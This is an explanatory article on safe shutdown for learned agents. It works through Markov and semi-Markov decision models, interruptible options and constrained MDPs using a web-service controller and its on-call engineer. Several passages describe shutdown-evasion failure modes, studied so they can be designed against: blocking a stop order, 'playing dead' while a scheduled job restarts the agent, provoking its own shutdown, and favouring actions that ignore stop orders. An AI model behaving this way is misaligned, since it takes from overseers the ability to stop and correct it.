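# Safe shutdown and preserved oversight for learned agents in sequential decision problems

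## Two kinds of shutdown and the decision model they share

A learned agent is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Many such agents repeatedly observe their surroundings and act, often for as long as someone keeps them running. Research on safe shutdown concerns how that activity should end. Part of it comes from operations research and control engineering, which have a long literature on when to retire a machine. The rest comes from AI safety, where researchers worry about programs that people cannot turn off.

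"Shutdown" covers two decisions. An agent may have to decide whether to stop the system it operates, such as a server or a power plant, or whether to let a person stop the agent itself. An agent can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, a controller could be excellent at judging when to stop a failing machine but keep running after a person orders it to quit, while a controller that always obeys orders could run a machine until it burns out because nobody told it to stop.

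Suppose a learned controller runs a web service. Once a minute it reads the error rate, the traffic and the state of the disks. When a warning appears, such as a disk starting to return bad data, the controller has three options. It can continue. It can stop the service in an orderly way, finishing open requests and saving the data first. Or it can cut the power, which is quicker but may leave the database half-written. An on-call engineer is the controller's *overseer*, the person entitled to watch, correct and stop it. The engineer reads its logs and can send it a stop order, after which staff run the service by hand.

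Programs similar to this one already work on real services. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, counts four agent systems with reported production use. Much of their work is diagnosis. XiHe, for example, assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in twelve months. DualLane also executes repair plans, and after more than a year its report put agent-induced errors at 7.1%. These production figures all come from the companies that built the agents, and nobody has independently replicated them.

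### The Markov decision process

Either shutdown decision fits a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice that dates from the 1950s. An MDP has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, here "running", "running with a warning", "off" and "damaged";
- a set of actions $A$, here continue, stop in an orderly way and cut power;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
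- a reward $r(s, a)$, a number that scores each step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the further off they are.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state can include relevant history. For example, if a third restart within an hour is riskier than a first, the modeller can add a count of recent restarts to the state.

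A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *value* of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ The *action value* or *Q-value*, $Q^\pi(s, a)$, is the same sum for an agent that takes action $a$ now and follows the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, which an asterisk marks, the two quantities satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

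$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, and a state is worth as much as the best action available in it. Cleynen, de Saporta and colleagues (2025) recall in *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* that a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state, without randomizing or depending on the time.

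The discount factor also has an interpretation relevant to shutdown. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, that discounting by $\gamma$ amounts to assuming a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the interaction ends at the next step. A factor of 0.9 thus corresponds to a 10% chance of ending at each step.

Anyone who knows the transition probabilities and rewards can solve the Bellman equation by computation alone, but the operator of a web service rarely knows them. *Reinforcement learning* methods instead find a good policy from experience. Q-learning, for example, keeps a running estimate of $Q(s,a)$ and after every step moves it a little towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Other methods adjust the policy directly, or learn a model of the environment and plan inside it. This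 complicates shutdown because an agent that learns what an action does by trying it may cause permanent damage before it learns to avoid that action.

### Actions with no way back

An *absorbing state* is one that the system never leaves once it has entered, and Murphy's definition adds that every further step earns a reward of 0. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without anyone resetting their environment, uses a wider notion, in which the agent is in an absorbing state as soon as no sequence of permitted actions leads back to the starting conditions. If the chance of falling into such a state at step $t$ is $\varepsilon_t$, the chance of having avoided it so far is the product of the terms $(1 - \varepsilon_t)$. At a constant 5% per step, that product drops below one half after 14 steps and to about a tenth after 45. *REVERSAL-BENCH* concludes that an agent that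 cannot wholly avoid such hazards inevitably ends up trapped. This is true if the risk is constant, but not always if it shrinks. If the risk starts at 5% and halves at every step, the agent has about a 90% chance of never being trapped.

An *irreversible action* is one after which no policy can return the system to its previous state. It need not lead to an absorbing state, and it need not be bad. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) contrasts dropping a glass, which an agent with only some glue cannot undo, with stirring cream into coffee, which no one can undo or wants to. The glass example also shows that irreversibility depends on what the agent can do. Similarly, an engineer with a backup may be able to restore a database that the controller cannot repair.

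A *service-affecting action* interrupts or degrades what users receive. People tend to run this together with irreversibility, because the dramatic cases have both properties, but in the web service they come apart easily. An orderly stop takes the site down for every user, and a restart brings it back: service-affecting, reversible. Deleting the only copy of last month's logs disturbs no user at all, and no later action restores them: irreversible, not service-affecting. Cutting the power always interrupts service and, with some probability, also corrupts the database for good. Adding a spare server does neither. A rule that limits only downtime would let the log deletion through, and a rule that limits only irreversible steps would allow an orderly stop every ten minutes. (Actions also differ in how long they take, which the plain MDP ignores.)

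### When stopping is worth it

The controller receives a reward of 1 for each step that the service runs, and its discount factor is 0.9. If nothing can go wrong, the value $V$ of running forever satisfies $V = 1 + 0.9V$, so $V = 10$. Being off has a value of 0 because it brings no reward.

Now the disk warning appears, and from here on every step carries a 5% chance of damage that ends the service permanently. The damaged state, like the off state, is worth 0:

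$$V = 1 + 0.9\,(0.95\,V + 0.05 \times 0), \qquad V = \frac{1}{0.145} \approx 6.9.$$

Running is now worth almost a third less, but it is still worth far more than stopping. The damage only takes away future running time, which a controller that stops gives up anyway.

The answer changes once damage costs something in itself, lost customer records for instance. Let it cost 50, once, on the step after it strikes. Then

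$$V = 1 + 0.9\,(0.95\,V - 0.05 \times 50), \qquad V = \frac{-1.25}{0.145} \approx -8.6.$$

Stopping is worth 0, so stopping at once is best. Taking one more step before stopping is also worse, with a Q-value of $1 - 0.9 \times 0.05 \times 50 = -1.25$.

The break-even point is where one step's reward equals one step's expected damage, $1 = 0.9 \times 0.05 \times D$, which gives a damage penalty $D$ of about 22. The discount factor has little effect on this point. Raising it to 0.99 multiplies the value of trouble-free running by ten but lowers the break-even penalty only to about 20. The level of risk matters much more. At 1% per step instead of 5%, the damage penalty would have to exceed about 111 for stopping to be better. If stopping also carries a penalty, say 5 for dropped orders, the break-even damage penalty at 5% risk rises from 22 to about 38.

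Real shutdown decisions have the same structure with more states. *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants* (2026) models a plant operator who either keeps running and collects the operating profit, or closes and pays a one-time decommissioning cost, less salvage value. The carbon price moves at random between three levels, and closure is final, so a plant closed in a bad year cannot reopen when conditions improve. In the maintenance example of *Optimal stopping time on discounted semi-Markov processes* (2021), a machine is in normal operation, minor failure or serious failure, and its owner can keep paying for upkeep or pay a terminal cost to stop. With the paper's numbers, the best rule is to continue through minor failures and stop at the first serious one.

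Work on cyberattacks comes closer to the web service. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) gives the defender of an IT system two actions, continue and stop, and stopping ends the process with a one-off reward. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) allows several stops, and only the last ends the process, which better fits a service that can restart.

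In both studies the defender observes only signs of the true state, just as the web controller observes a warning but not the fault. A model with this feature is a *partially observable* MDP. Cleynen and colleagues measure the effect of partial observability on a simulated cancer patient over 50 visits. Relapse and treatment both carry costs, and death, an absorbing state, costs 200. Under the best policy, the average total cost is about 36 when the doctor sees the patient's exact condition. It rises to about 42, based on an approximate solution, when the doctor sees only a noisy blood marker.

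### The agent's own off state

An agent that someone has switched off takes no more actions and collects no more reward, so in an MDP shutdown is an absorbing state worth 0. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses this model, with an action named OFF that leads with certainty to a null state where the reward is always 0. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) uses a set of "safe states" that the agent cannot leave. The modeller decides which states belong in the set, such as those where the agent has switched itself off or those where it has handed control to people for the rest of the run.

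The same calculation can include the overseer. Suppose the disk is healthy, but at every step there is a 5% chance that the engineer orders the controller to stop, and the controller obeys. The value of running is again $1/0.145$, or about 6.9, as it was for damage without a repair bill. The equation does not distinguish an accident from a legitimate order, and a controller that could block the order would bring the value back to 10. The designer also chose to give the controller zero reward after a stop order, even though staff keep the site up and users notice nothing.

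The bare MDP does not make clear who does what. *Human Control* (2023) models the shutdown problem as a causal chain in which the agent's earlier behaviour influences the human's command, the command influences the agent's decision to obey, that decision influences whether shutdown happens, and shutdown influences the outcome for the human. Because the chain separates the decision to obey from the shutdown itself, it can represent two kinds of stop order. One is a message that the controller may or may not act on. The other takes effect directly, as when the engineer kills the controller's process, so the controller's only decisions are the ones it made beforehand.

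An agent that appears to be off must also actually be off. Gunter and colleagues describe an agent "playing dead" by moving to a state that closely resembles a safe state but that it can leave. In the web service, a controller could go silent after the stop order while a scheduled job is set to restart it. *REVERSAL-BENCH* reports a related difficulty in telling harmless stillness from harmful stillness. Some detectors of irreversible change check whether a sequence of states would look different in reverse, but a system at rest looks the same in both directions whether it is idle or permanently stuck.

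Researchers also disagree about what a well-behaved agent may do before it receives a shutdown order. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) starts from an influential formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which requires an agent to shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, not to try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might be right to encourage people to stop it. This change would allow a web controller that detects a fault in its own software to ask the engineer to take over, which Thornley's formulation forbids.

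Thorstad's version seems more sensible for that case, but the figures above show why Thornley wanted the ban. When the penalty for damage is 50, running is worth −8.6 to the controller and being off is worth 0. If damage also stops counting against the controller once it is off, it gains as much by provoking its own stop order as by stopping the service. If it provokes the order, the disk keeps failing with someone else in charge.

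## Modelling actions that take time or cannot be undone

For the web controller, the "continue" action lasts a minute. An orderly stop might take five minutes, and restoring the database from a backup might take six hours. An MDP counts each of these as one step, which can reverse the decision about when to stop.

Suppose a machine earns 10 an hour. A warning appears after 80 hours, and if nobody stops the machine it fails after 100. A failure costs 200 and takes 50 hours to repair. Stopping at the warning costs 20 and takes 5 hours. Either way the machine then starts afresh.

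| | Run to failure | Stop at the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per cycle | 1,000 | 800 |
| Cost of repair or service | 200 | 20 |
| Net reward per cycle | 800 | 780 |
| Length of cycle | 150 hours | 85 hours |
| Net reward per hour | 5.3 | 9.2 |

An operator who runs the machine to failure earns slightly more per cycle. But an operator who stops at every warning completes about 103 cycles a year instead of 58, and so earns about 80,400 a year instead of 46,700.

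### The semi-Markov decision process

A *semi-Markov decision process* (SMDP) is an MDP in which each action lasts a random time before the agent can choose again. The moments of choice are *decision epochs*. Instead of transition probabilities, the model has a *kernel* $K(t, s' \mid s, a)$. Bhabak and Saha (2021), in *Risk-Sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities*, define it as the joint probability that the system stays in state $s$ for at most a time $t$ and then moves to state $s'$. (Papers usually write the kernel as $Q$, a letter that here already stands for action values.)

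For example, if $K(5, \text{off} \mid \text{warning}, \text{orderly stop}) = 0.7$, an orderly stop has a 70% chance of finishing within five minutes and leaving the service off. As $t$ grows, the kernel approaches the ordinary transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The kernel covers duration and outcome together because they often depend on each other. If a stop takes twenty minutes, some program has probably hung, and the database is more likely to end up damaged.

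Discounting now has to follow the clock. With a discount rate $\beta$, a reward at time $t$ counts for $e^{-\beta t}$ of its face value, so the earlier factor of 0.9 per one-minute step corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.105 per minute. If $r(s,a)$ is the reward per unit of time, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) \int_0^\infty e^{-\beta t}\Big(1 - \sum_{s'} K(t, s' \mid s,a)\Big)\,dt \;+\; \sum_{s'} \int_0^\infty e^{-\beta t}\, V^*(s')\, K(dt, s' \mid s,a) \right\}.$$

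The expression in round brackets is the probability that the action is still running at time $t$, so the first part is the discounted reward collected while the action lasts. The second part is the discounted value of the state in which it ends. A one-off payment such as a repair bill adds a further term.

This equation requires the whole distribution of durations, because using only the mean can give the wrong result. Suppose 90% of actions take 1 minute and 10% take 100 minutes, for a mean of 10.9 minutes. Whatever follows an action keeps 81% of its value on average, but would keep only 32% if every action took exactly 10.9 minutes.

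Bhabak and Saha also need a condition that rules out infinitely many decisions in a finite time. Every action must have at least a fixed positive chance of lasting longer than some fixed positive length of time, with the same two values for all actions. Real restarts satisfy this condition, but a careless model can violate it by letting a failed retry take no time.

The maintenance example in *Optimal stopping time on discounted semi-Markov processes* shows how much durations can matter. The machine stays in normal operation for 10 time units on average, in minor failure for half a unit and in serious failure for one unit. Upkeep costs 5, 30 and 80 per unit in these conditions, a final stop costs 300, 350 and 400, and the discount rate is 0.05. Under the best rule, which is to stop at the first serious failure, the expected discounted cost from normal operation is about 148. If a modeller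 instead assumes that every condition lasts one unit on average, the expected cost of the same rule rises to about 308. Stopping immediately costs 300, so the modeller would scrap a healthy machine.

### Reward per hour

A web service may run for years and restart many times, so its operator may care more about the long-run average than about discounted reward. If the system keeps returning to a fresh state, the average reward $g$ is

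$$g = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{reward per cycle}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{length of cycle}]}.$$

Averaging each cycle's hourly rate gives the wrong answer. If half of all cycles last 1 hour and earn 10, and the other half last 99 hours and earn nothing, the service earns 0.1 an hour, although the average of the two rates is 5.

The best achievable average $g^*$ satisfies an equation of its own:

$$h(s) = \max_a \Big\{ R(s,a) - g^*\,\tau(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') \Big\}.$$

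Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected total reward during the action, $\tau(s,a)$ is its mean duration, and differences in $h(s)$ measure how much better it is to start in one state than in another. The term $-g^*\tau$ subtracts an amount proportional to the action's mean duration.

In the example, if the machine keeps running after the warning, it earns another 200 and then loses 200, for a net reward of 0 over 70 hours. Stopping it gives a net reward of −20 over 5 hours. Subtracting 9.2 for each hour lowers these rewards to about −642 and −66.

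Software written for ordinary MDPs can solve this problem after a transformation, which researchers usually attribute to Schweitzer (1971). The modeller picks a step length $\eta$ no longer than the shortest mean duration. Each action then earns its reward per hour at every step, and ends at each step with probability $\eta/\tau(s,a)$:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \frac{R(s,a)}{\tau(s,a)}, \qquad \tilde P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\eta}{\tau(s,a)}\,P(s' \mid s,a) + \Big(1 - \frac{\eta}{\tau(s,a)}\Big)\mathbb{1}[s' = s].$$

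A long action thus becomes a state that the system leaves slowly. With a step of 5 hours, normal running earns 10 and ends with probability 1/16. Stopping at the warning earns −4 and always ends after one step. Continuing past the warning earns 0 and ends with probability 1/14. A cycle that stops at the warning takes 17 steps on average and earns $16 \times 10 - 4 = 156$, or 9.2 per step. A cycle that continues to failure takes 30 steps on average and earns 160, or 5.3 per step. These are the hourly figures from the table.

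The transformation works because subtracting $h(s)$ from both sides of the equation and dividing by $\tau(s,a)$ does not change which action is best. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives the simpler version for an MDP, in which every action has the same chance of keeping the system in its current state. This version also preserves the average-optimal policies.

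Schweitzer also designed an iterative algorithm for SMDPs. According to *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024), it converges whenever the best average reward is the same from every starting state. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (Yu, Wan and Sutton, 2025) proves that a version that learns from experience converges in finite "weakly communicating" SMDPs. Roughly, an SMDP is weakly communicating if, for any two states that the system can keep revisiting, some policy leads from one to the other.

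Permanent damage violates that condition if the agent could have avoided it, since no policy leads out of the damaged state. Unavoidable damage is a worse problem, because the long-run average reward can be the same for very different risks. If the damaged state earns nothing and every cycle carries the same risk of damage, the average is 0 whether that risk is one in ten or one in a million, because damage eventually occurs in both cases. The average is therefore a reasonable measure for repeated outages, but a model with irreversible damage needs discounted reward or a finite horizon.

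### Stopping as an action

In an optimal stopping problem, a decision-maker chooses when to end a process that otherwise runs by itself. *Optimal stopping time on discounted semi-Markov processes* turns this problem into an SMDP by giving the decision-maker two actions, continue and stop, and adding an absorbing state for the stopped system. The stop action lasts one time unit and incurs cost at a rate of $\beta g(s)/(1-e^{-\beta})$, so its discounted total is exactly the terminal cost $g(s)$. The paper proves that every stopping rule corresponds to a policy in this SMDP with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

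The best rule is to stop on first reaching a state where stopping costs no more than continuing. In the maintenance example, the only such state is serious failure, where stopping costs 400 and continuing would cost 416. The margin is 4%, so a small error in the estimated upkeep cost could change the decision.

Many services also have an end date, such as when a contract expires. *Optimal Stopping Time on Semi-Markov Processes with Finite Horizon* (Chen, Guo and Liao, 2021) adds a deadline. Stopping before the deadline incurs a terminal cost, but reaching it does not, so the best policy depends on the time left. If a fault costs 2 an hour and an early stop costs 20, stopping lowers the total cost only when more than 10 hours remain.

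In both models the decision-maker can stop only when the state changes. This is harmless if the chance of a change is the same at every moment, because waiting then provides no new information. But a disk that has run hot for ten hours may be closer to failure than one that has run hot for ten minutes. *A Sojourn-Based Approach to Semi-Markov Reinforcement Learning* (Ascione and Cuomo, 2022) lets the agent change its action while it waits, depending on how long the system has been in its current state.

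### What the state must record

Ascione and Cuomo show that a discrete-time process is semi-Markov exactly when the pair of its state and the time already spent in that state is Markov. A modeller can therefore keep an ordinary MDP by including that time in the state, but the MDP will have many more states.

The web controller needs such a clock to track the time since its last stop. *Increasing Server Availability for Overall System Security* (2014) describes "software aging", in which long-running programs, including web servers, slow down and fail more often. Possible causes are memory and file locks that a program never releases, and accumulating rounding errors. Operators respond with "rejuvenation", which means stopping the program at a convenient time, cleaning its internal state and restarting it.

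The kind of restart matters too. *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (2018) distinguishes a cold restart, which returns the system to its initial state, from a much less disruptive warm restart, after which the system is still prone to failure. A controller that resets its clock to zero after a warm restart would overestimate the server's health. During a restart, the state must also include how long the restart has been running. If a restart normally takes ten minutes, the controller should keep waiting after nine, but after an hour the restart has probably hung.

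Whether the controller should stop can depend on which repair options remain. With a damage penalty of 50, running on the failing disk was worth −8.6, so the controller should stop at once. If it has one spare disk that prevents data loss from the first failure, and it will stop after that failure, running is worth $1/0.145$, or about 6.9, so it should keep running. The warning is the same in both situations, and a model that leaves out the spare cannot distinguish them.

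The state should also include whether each oversight channel works, both to help protect those channels and to help predict what happens next. If the link that carries stop orders is down, the engineer may have no way to halt a bad database migration except by cutting the power.

Some objectives need another entry in the state. Bhabak and Saha study decision-makers who care about the risk of a very large total cost as well as the average total cost, and they add the cost so far to the state. A limit on total outage would similarly require adding the outage so far.

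The number of states grows quickly as these details are added. A model with four basic conditions, 60 clock values, three restart stages, four levels of spare parts and two channels that can each be working or broken has up to 11,520 states. Many of these never occur, but the modeller still has to decide which distinctions to keep.

### A maintenance study

*Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (Drent, Kapodistria and Resing, 2019) applies an SMDP to the gearbox of a wind turbine. The gearbox starts in perfect condition. On average, it develops a defect after about 3.2 years and fails after another 3.2 years. A failure costs €300,000, including lost production. Technicians can try to repair a defect before the gearbox fails, but each attempt has only a 60% chance of success.

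Repairing the gearbox during a planned service costs €1,000. Technicians can also repair it when a neighbouring turbine's breakdown brings them nearby, which costs €2,000 in the main example. The state contains the gearbox's condition, the type of event and the time until the next planned service. If the state left out that time, the model could not represent the choice between repairing the gearbox now and waiting a short time for a cheaper repair.

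Drent and colleagues prove that the best policy is to leave a perfect gearbox alone. With these costs, it is best to repair a defective one at every planned service, but at an unplanned opportunity only if the next planned service is far enough away. This threshold is about a month when planned services come once a year, unplanned opportunities come four times a year and repairs always succeed.

| Policy, with a planned service every six months | Cost per year |
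|---|---|
| Repair only after failure | €46,500 |
| Repair at planned services only | €12,927 |
| Best policy, with four unplanned opportunities a year | €7,023 |

The cycle formula reproduces the first of these costs by dividing €300,000 by an average life of about 6.45 years. Most of the saving comes from planned service, which at €1,000 costs far less than a failure. In the model, planned repair is worthwhile whenever a failure costs more than about €3,300.

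The 60% success rate has little influence on the best policy here. An operator who wrongly assumed that repairs always succeed would pay €7,067 a year, less than 1% more. The success rate matters a lot with costs typical of the machines that print computer chips, where preventive repair costs more than a third as much as failure. The best policy for those machines uses some unplanned opportunities if repairs always succeed, but none if the success rate is below about 83%.

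These costs were calculated from a model, not measured on a wind farm. The failure rates come partly from Swedish data from 1997 to 2005, and the model assumes that the operator, unlike the web controller, always knows the machine's true condition.

### Stop orders behind long actions

In Drent and colleagues' model, the next chance to act may be months away. That delay is acceptable for managing a gearbox but not for stopping an agent. If the agent reads an overseer's stop orders only at decision epochs, it will not read an order that arrives during an action until the action finishes.

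Suppose the agent works without pauses and orders arrive at random moments. An order is more likely to arrive during a long action than a short one, in proportion to the action's length $T$. On average it arrives halfway through and waits $T/2$. Combining the two gives the mean wait:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wait}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[T \cdot T/2]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[T^2]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

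In the earlier example, 90% of the agent's actions take 1 minute and 10% take 100 minutes. The mean action takes 10.9 minutes and $\mathbb{E}[T^2]$ is 1,000.9, so the mean wait is about 46 minutes, compared with about 5 minutes for half the mean action length. The agent spends 92% of its time in long actions, so most orders arrive during one. An engineer who sees mostly one-minute entries in the action log would therefore underestimate the wait.

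The formula can underestimate the wait, because real orders do not arrive at random. An engineer often sends one in response to something the agent has just started. If the engineer objects to a 100-minute migration two minutes after it begins, the order waits 98 minutes.

Neither the discounted nor the average objective accounts for this delay unless the designer adds a penalty for it. If orders are rare and arrive at a rate $\lambda$, and the penalty is $w$ per minute of waiting, an action of length $T$ adds an expected penalty of about $\lambda w T^2/2$. A 100-minute action therefore adds 10,000 times as much as a 1-minute action, which gives the agent a reason to split long jobs into shorter ones.

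If the agent splits each 100-minute action into ten 10-minute actions, the mean wait falls from 46 minutes to under 5, and no order waits longer than 10 minutes.

### Breaking off a long action

Reinforcement learning has a standard model of a multi-step action, the *option*, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 1999. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes its three parts: the states in which the option can start, a policy that chooses the individual steps, and a function $\beta_o(s)$ that gives the probability that the option ends when it reaches state $s$. For example, an option for copying a database to a new disk can start if a backup exists. Its policy copies one table after another, and the option ends when the last table is complete.

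Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent which chooses only among options in an MDP and runs each one to its end faces an SMDP, as *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) notes. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) calls this way of running options "call-and-return". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) also uses it, so an option keeps control until its own termination condition is met or the episode ends. If that condition takes no account of stop orders, an order given while an option is running takes effect only after the option ends.

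The remedy is to include "stop order pending" in the state and set $\beta_o(s) = 1$ in every state where an order is pending and the system can safely halt. The framework already allows this, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists termination rules that respond to an event or a threshold. The agent can use the same mechanism for its own decisions, for example to abandon the copy if the new disk starts to fail.

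The ability to stop early changes what an option is worth to the agent. *The Termination Critic* (2019) gives the expected reward during an option as

$$R^o(s) = r^{\pi_o}(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p^{\pi_o}(s' \mid s)\,\big(1-\beta_o(s')\big)\,R^o(s').$$

Suppose an option earns a reward of 1 per step and has a 10% chance of ending by itself at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected discounted reward is about 5.3. If a stop order that ends the option also has a 5% chance of arriving at each step, the expected reward falls to about 4.3. An agent that considers only reward would choose the version of the option that ignores stop orders, so the designer should not leave that choice to the agent.

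A pending order to halt should not end an option at an arbitrary point, such as when a database page is half written. In some cases no early halt is acceptable. Cleynen and colleagues note that a cycle of chemotherapy, once begun, may have to last a minimum time before the doctor can stop it.

The system must be able to remain in a safe intermediate state without further action from the agent. A server running on a backup battery is not in such a state if the battery could run out before the engineer takes over. Someone must also be able to finish or undo the job from that state, so the original data must be intact and the agent must have released its locks. The log must record where the work stopped so that the engineer can take over. The agent must be able to reach such a state within a known time from any point in the action, so that the delay before shutdown has a limit.

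For the database copy, the end of each table can meet these requirements if the old disk keeps serving users throughout. The final switch to the new disk cannot stop halfway, so the controller should keep it short and check for orders immediately before it. Safe points make the job longer. If each of ten 10-minute pieces needs an extra minute to save its progress, a 100-minute job takes 110 minutes, and the mean wait in the earlier example rises from 4.6 to about 5.1 minutes.

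Sometimes even a short wait for the next safe point is too long, and the engineer can instead cut the power, at the risk of corrupting the database. If that risk is 5% and corruption counts as 50 units of harm, the expected harm is 2.5 units. If continued operation does 1 unit of harm per minute, cutting the power is better when the next safe point is more than two and a half minutes away. The engineer should make this comparison, because the shutdown order may be a response to harm that the controller's reward does not include.

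## Setting limits on damage and outage, and solving for the best policy

A designer can include a known harm in the controller's model in two ways. One is to subtract it from the reward, as the damage penalties in the earlier examples did. The other is to count it separately and set a limit. For example, if a service contract allows 40 minutes of downtime a month, the operator may not exceed that limit in exchange for more revenue.

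### The constrained model

A *constrained MDP* (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_K$ alongside the reward, and a limit $d_i$ on each. The problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, K,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy $\pi$ and $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is the same sum for cost $i$. Long-run averages or undiscounted totals can replace the discounted sums. For the web service, one cost might be 1 when permanent damage strikes and 0 otherwise, and another might be the minutes of outage. Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which Routledge publishes, is the standard book on the theory and covers both of the solution methods below.

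Suppose that at each warning the controller can continue, which earns 10 and has a 2% chance of causing permanent damage, or stop in an orderly way, which earns 4 and has no risk. The designer limits the average chance of damage to 0.5% per warning. For now, assume that what happens at one warning doesn't affect later ones. If the controller continues at a fraction $p$ of warnings, the average risk is $0.02p$, so $p$ can be at most one quarter. The best policy within the limit continues at a quarter of warnings and earns an average of $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 4 = 5.5$ per warning.

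This limit applies to the average, not to any single decision. The controller takes a 2% risk each time it continues, so a designer who would never accept that risk should delete the action from the model.

In an ordinary MDP with a last step, a designer can find the best policy by working backwards from that step. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) points out that this method fails once there are limits. Whether the controller may continue at one warning depends on how much risk it takes at all the others, so the designer has to solve for the whole policy at once.

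### A linear programme over visits

A *linear programme* maximises a weighted sum of unknown numbers, subject to equations and inequalities that are also weighted sums. Standard software solves very large ones. A CMDP becomes a linear programme if the unknowns are not the policy's probabilities but its *occupancy measure*, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state. In the discounted case, *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) uses the expected discounted number of visits multiplied by $1-\gamma$:

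$$q(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes all the entries sum to one. If $\mu_0(s)$ is the chance of starting in state $s$, the programme is

$$\begin{aligned} \max_{q \ge 0} \quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, q(s,a) \\ \text{subject to} \quad & \sum_a q(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s', \\ & \sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\, q(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\, d_i \quad \text{for every } i. \end{aligned}$$

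The equations in the middle, called the *flow equations*, require the visits to a state to equal the visits that begin there plus the discounted visits that arrive from elsewhere. Without them, the solution could put all its visits on the state with the highest reward. The last line contains the cost limits, which the factor $1-\gamma$ puts on the same scale as $q$.

The solution yields a policy by division, with a formula that *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives for problems with a fixed number of steps and that has the same form here:

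$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{q(s,a)}{\sum_b q(s,b)}.$$

If the policy never visits a state, the formula divides zero by zero. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) uses any rule fixed in advance for such states. The choice doesn't affect the mathematics, but it matters in practice because a real controller may well reach a state that its model rules out. For the web service, "hold and call the engineer" is a better default than whichever action is listed first.

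For long-run averages, the unknowns $x(s,a)$ are frequencies, and the flow equations require that the system enter each state as often as it leaves it. In an MDP the frequencies sum to one. In an SMDP the average reward is total reward divided by total time. Bricker, in *SMDP Intro*, a set of lecture slides, turns that ratio into a linear expression by rescaling the unknowns so that the denominator equals one:

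$$\begin{aligned} \max_{x \ge 0} \quad & \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, x(s,a) \\ \text{subject to} \quad & \sum_a x(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s', \\ & \sum_{s,a} \tau(s,a)\, x(s,a) = 1, \\ & \sum_{s,a} C_i(s,a)\, x(s,a) \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i. \end{aligned}$$

Now $x(s,a)$ is the number of times per hour that the agent starts action $a$ in state $s$, and $\tau(s,a)\,x(s,a)$ is the fraction of time it spends on that action. These fractions must sum to one. $C_i(s,a)$ is the expected cost over the whole action.

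Without the time weights, the programme would choose the wrong policy for the machine that fails after 100 hours. The machine's cycle contains two decisions, one at the start and one at the warning. If plain frequencies summed to one, each decision would have a frequency of one half, and the programme would choose running to failure, which earns 400 per decision, over stopping at the warning, which earns 390. With the weights, it compares earnings per hour and correctly chooses stopping at the warning, which earns 9.2 an hour against 5.3 for running to failure. The programme can also enforce a limit on outage. Stopping at the warning means 5 hours of service in every 85, so the machine is down 5.9% of the time, compared with 33% if it runs to failure.

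### Why the best policy may flip a coin

The agent never needs to randomise in an ordinary MDP, but it does in the warning example, because always stopping leaves some of the risk allowance unused and always continuing exceeds the limit.

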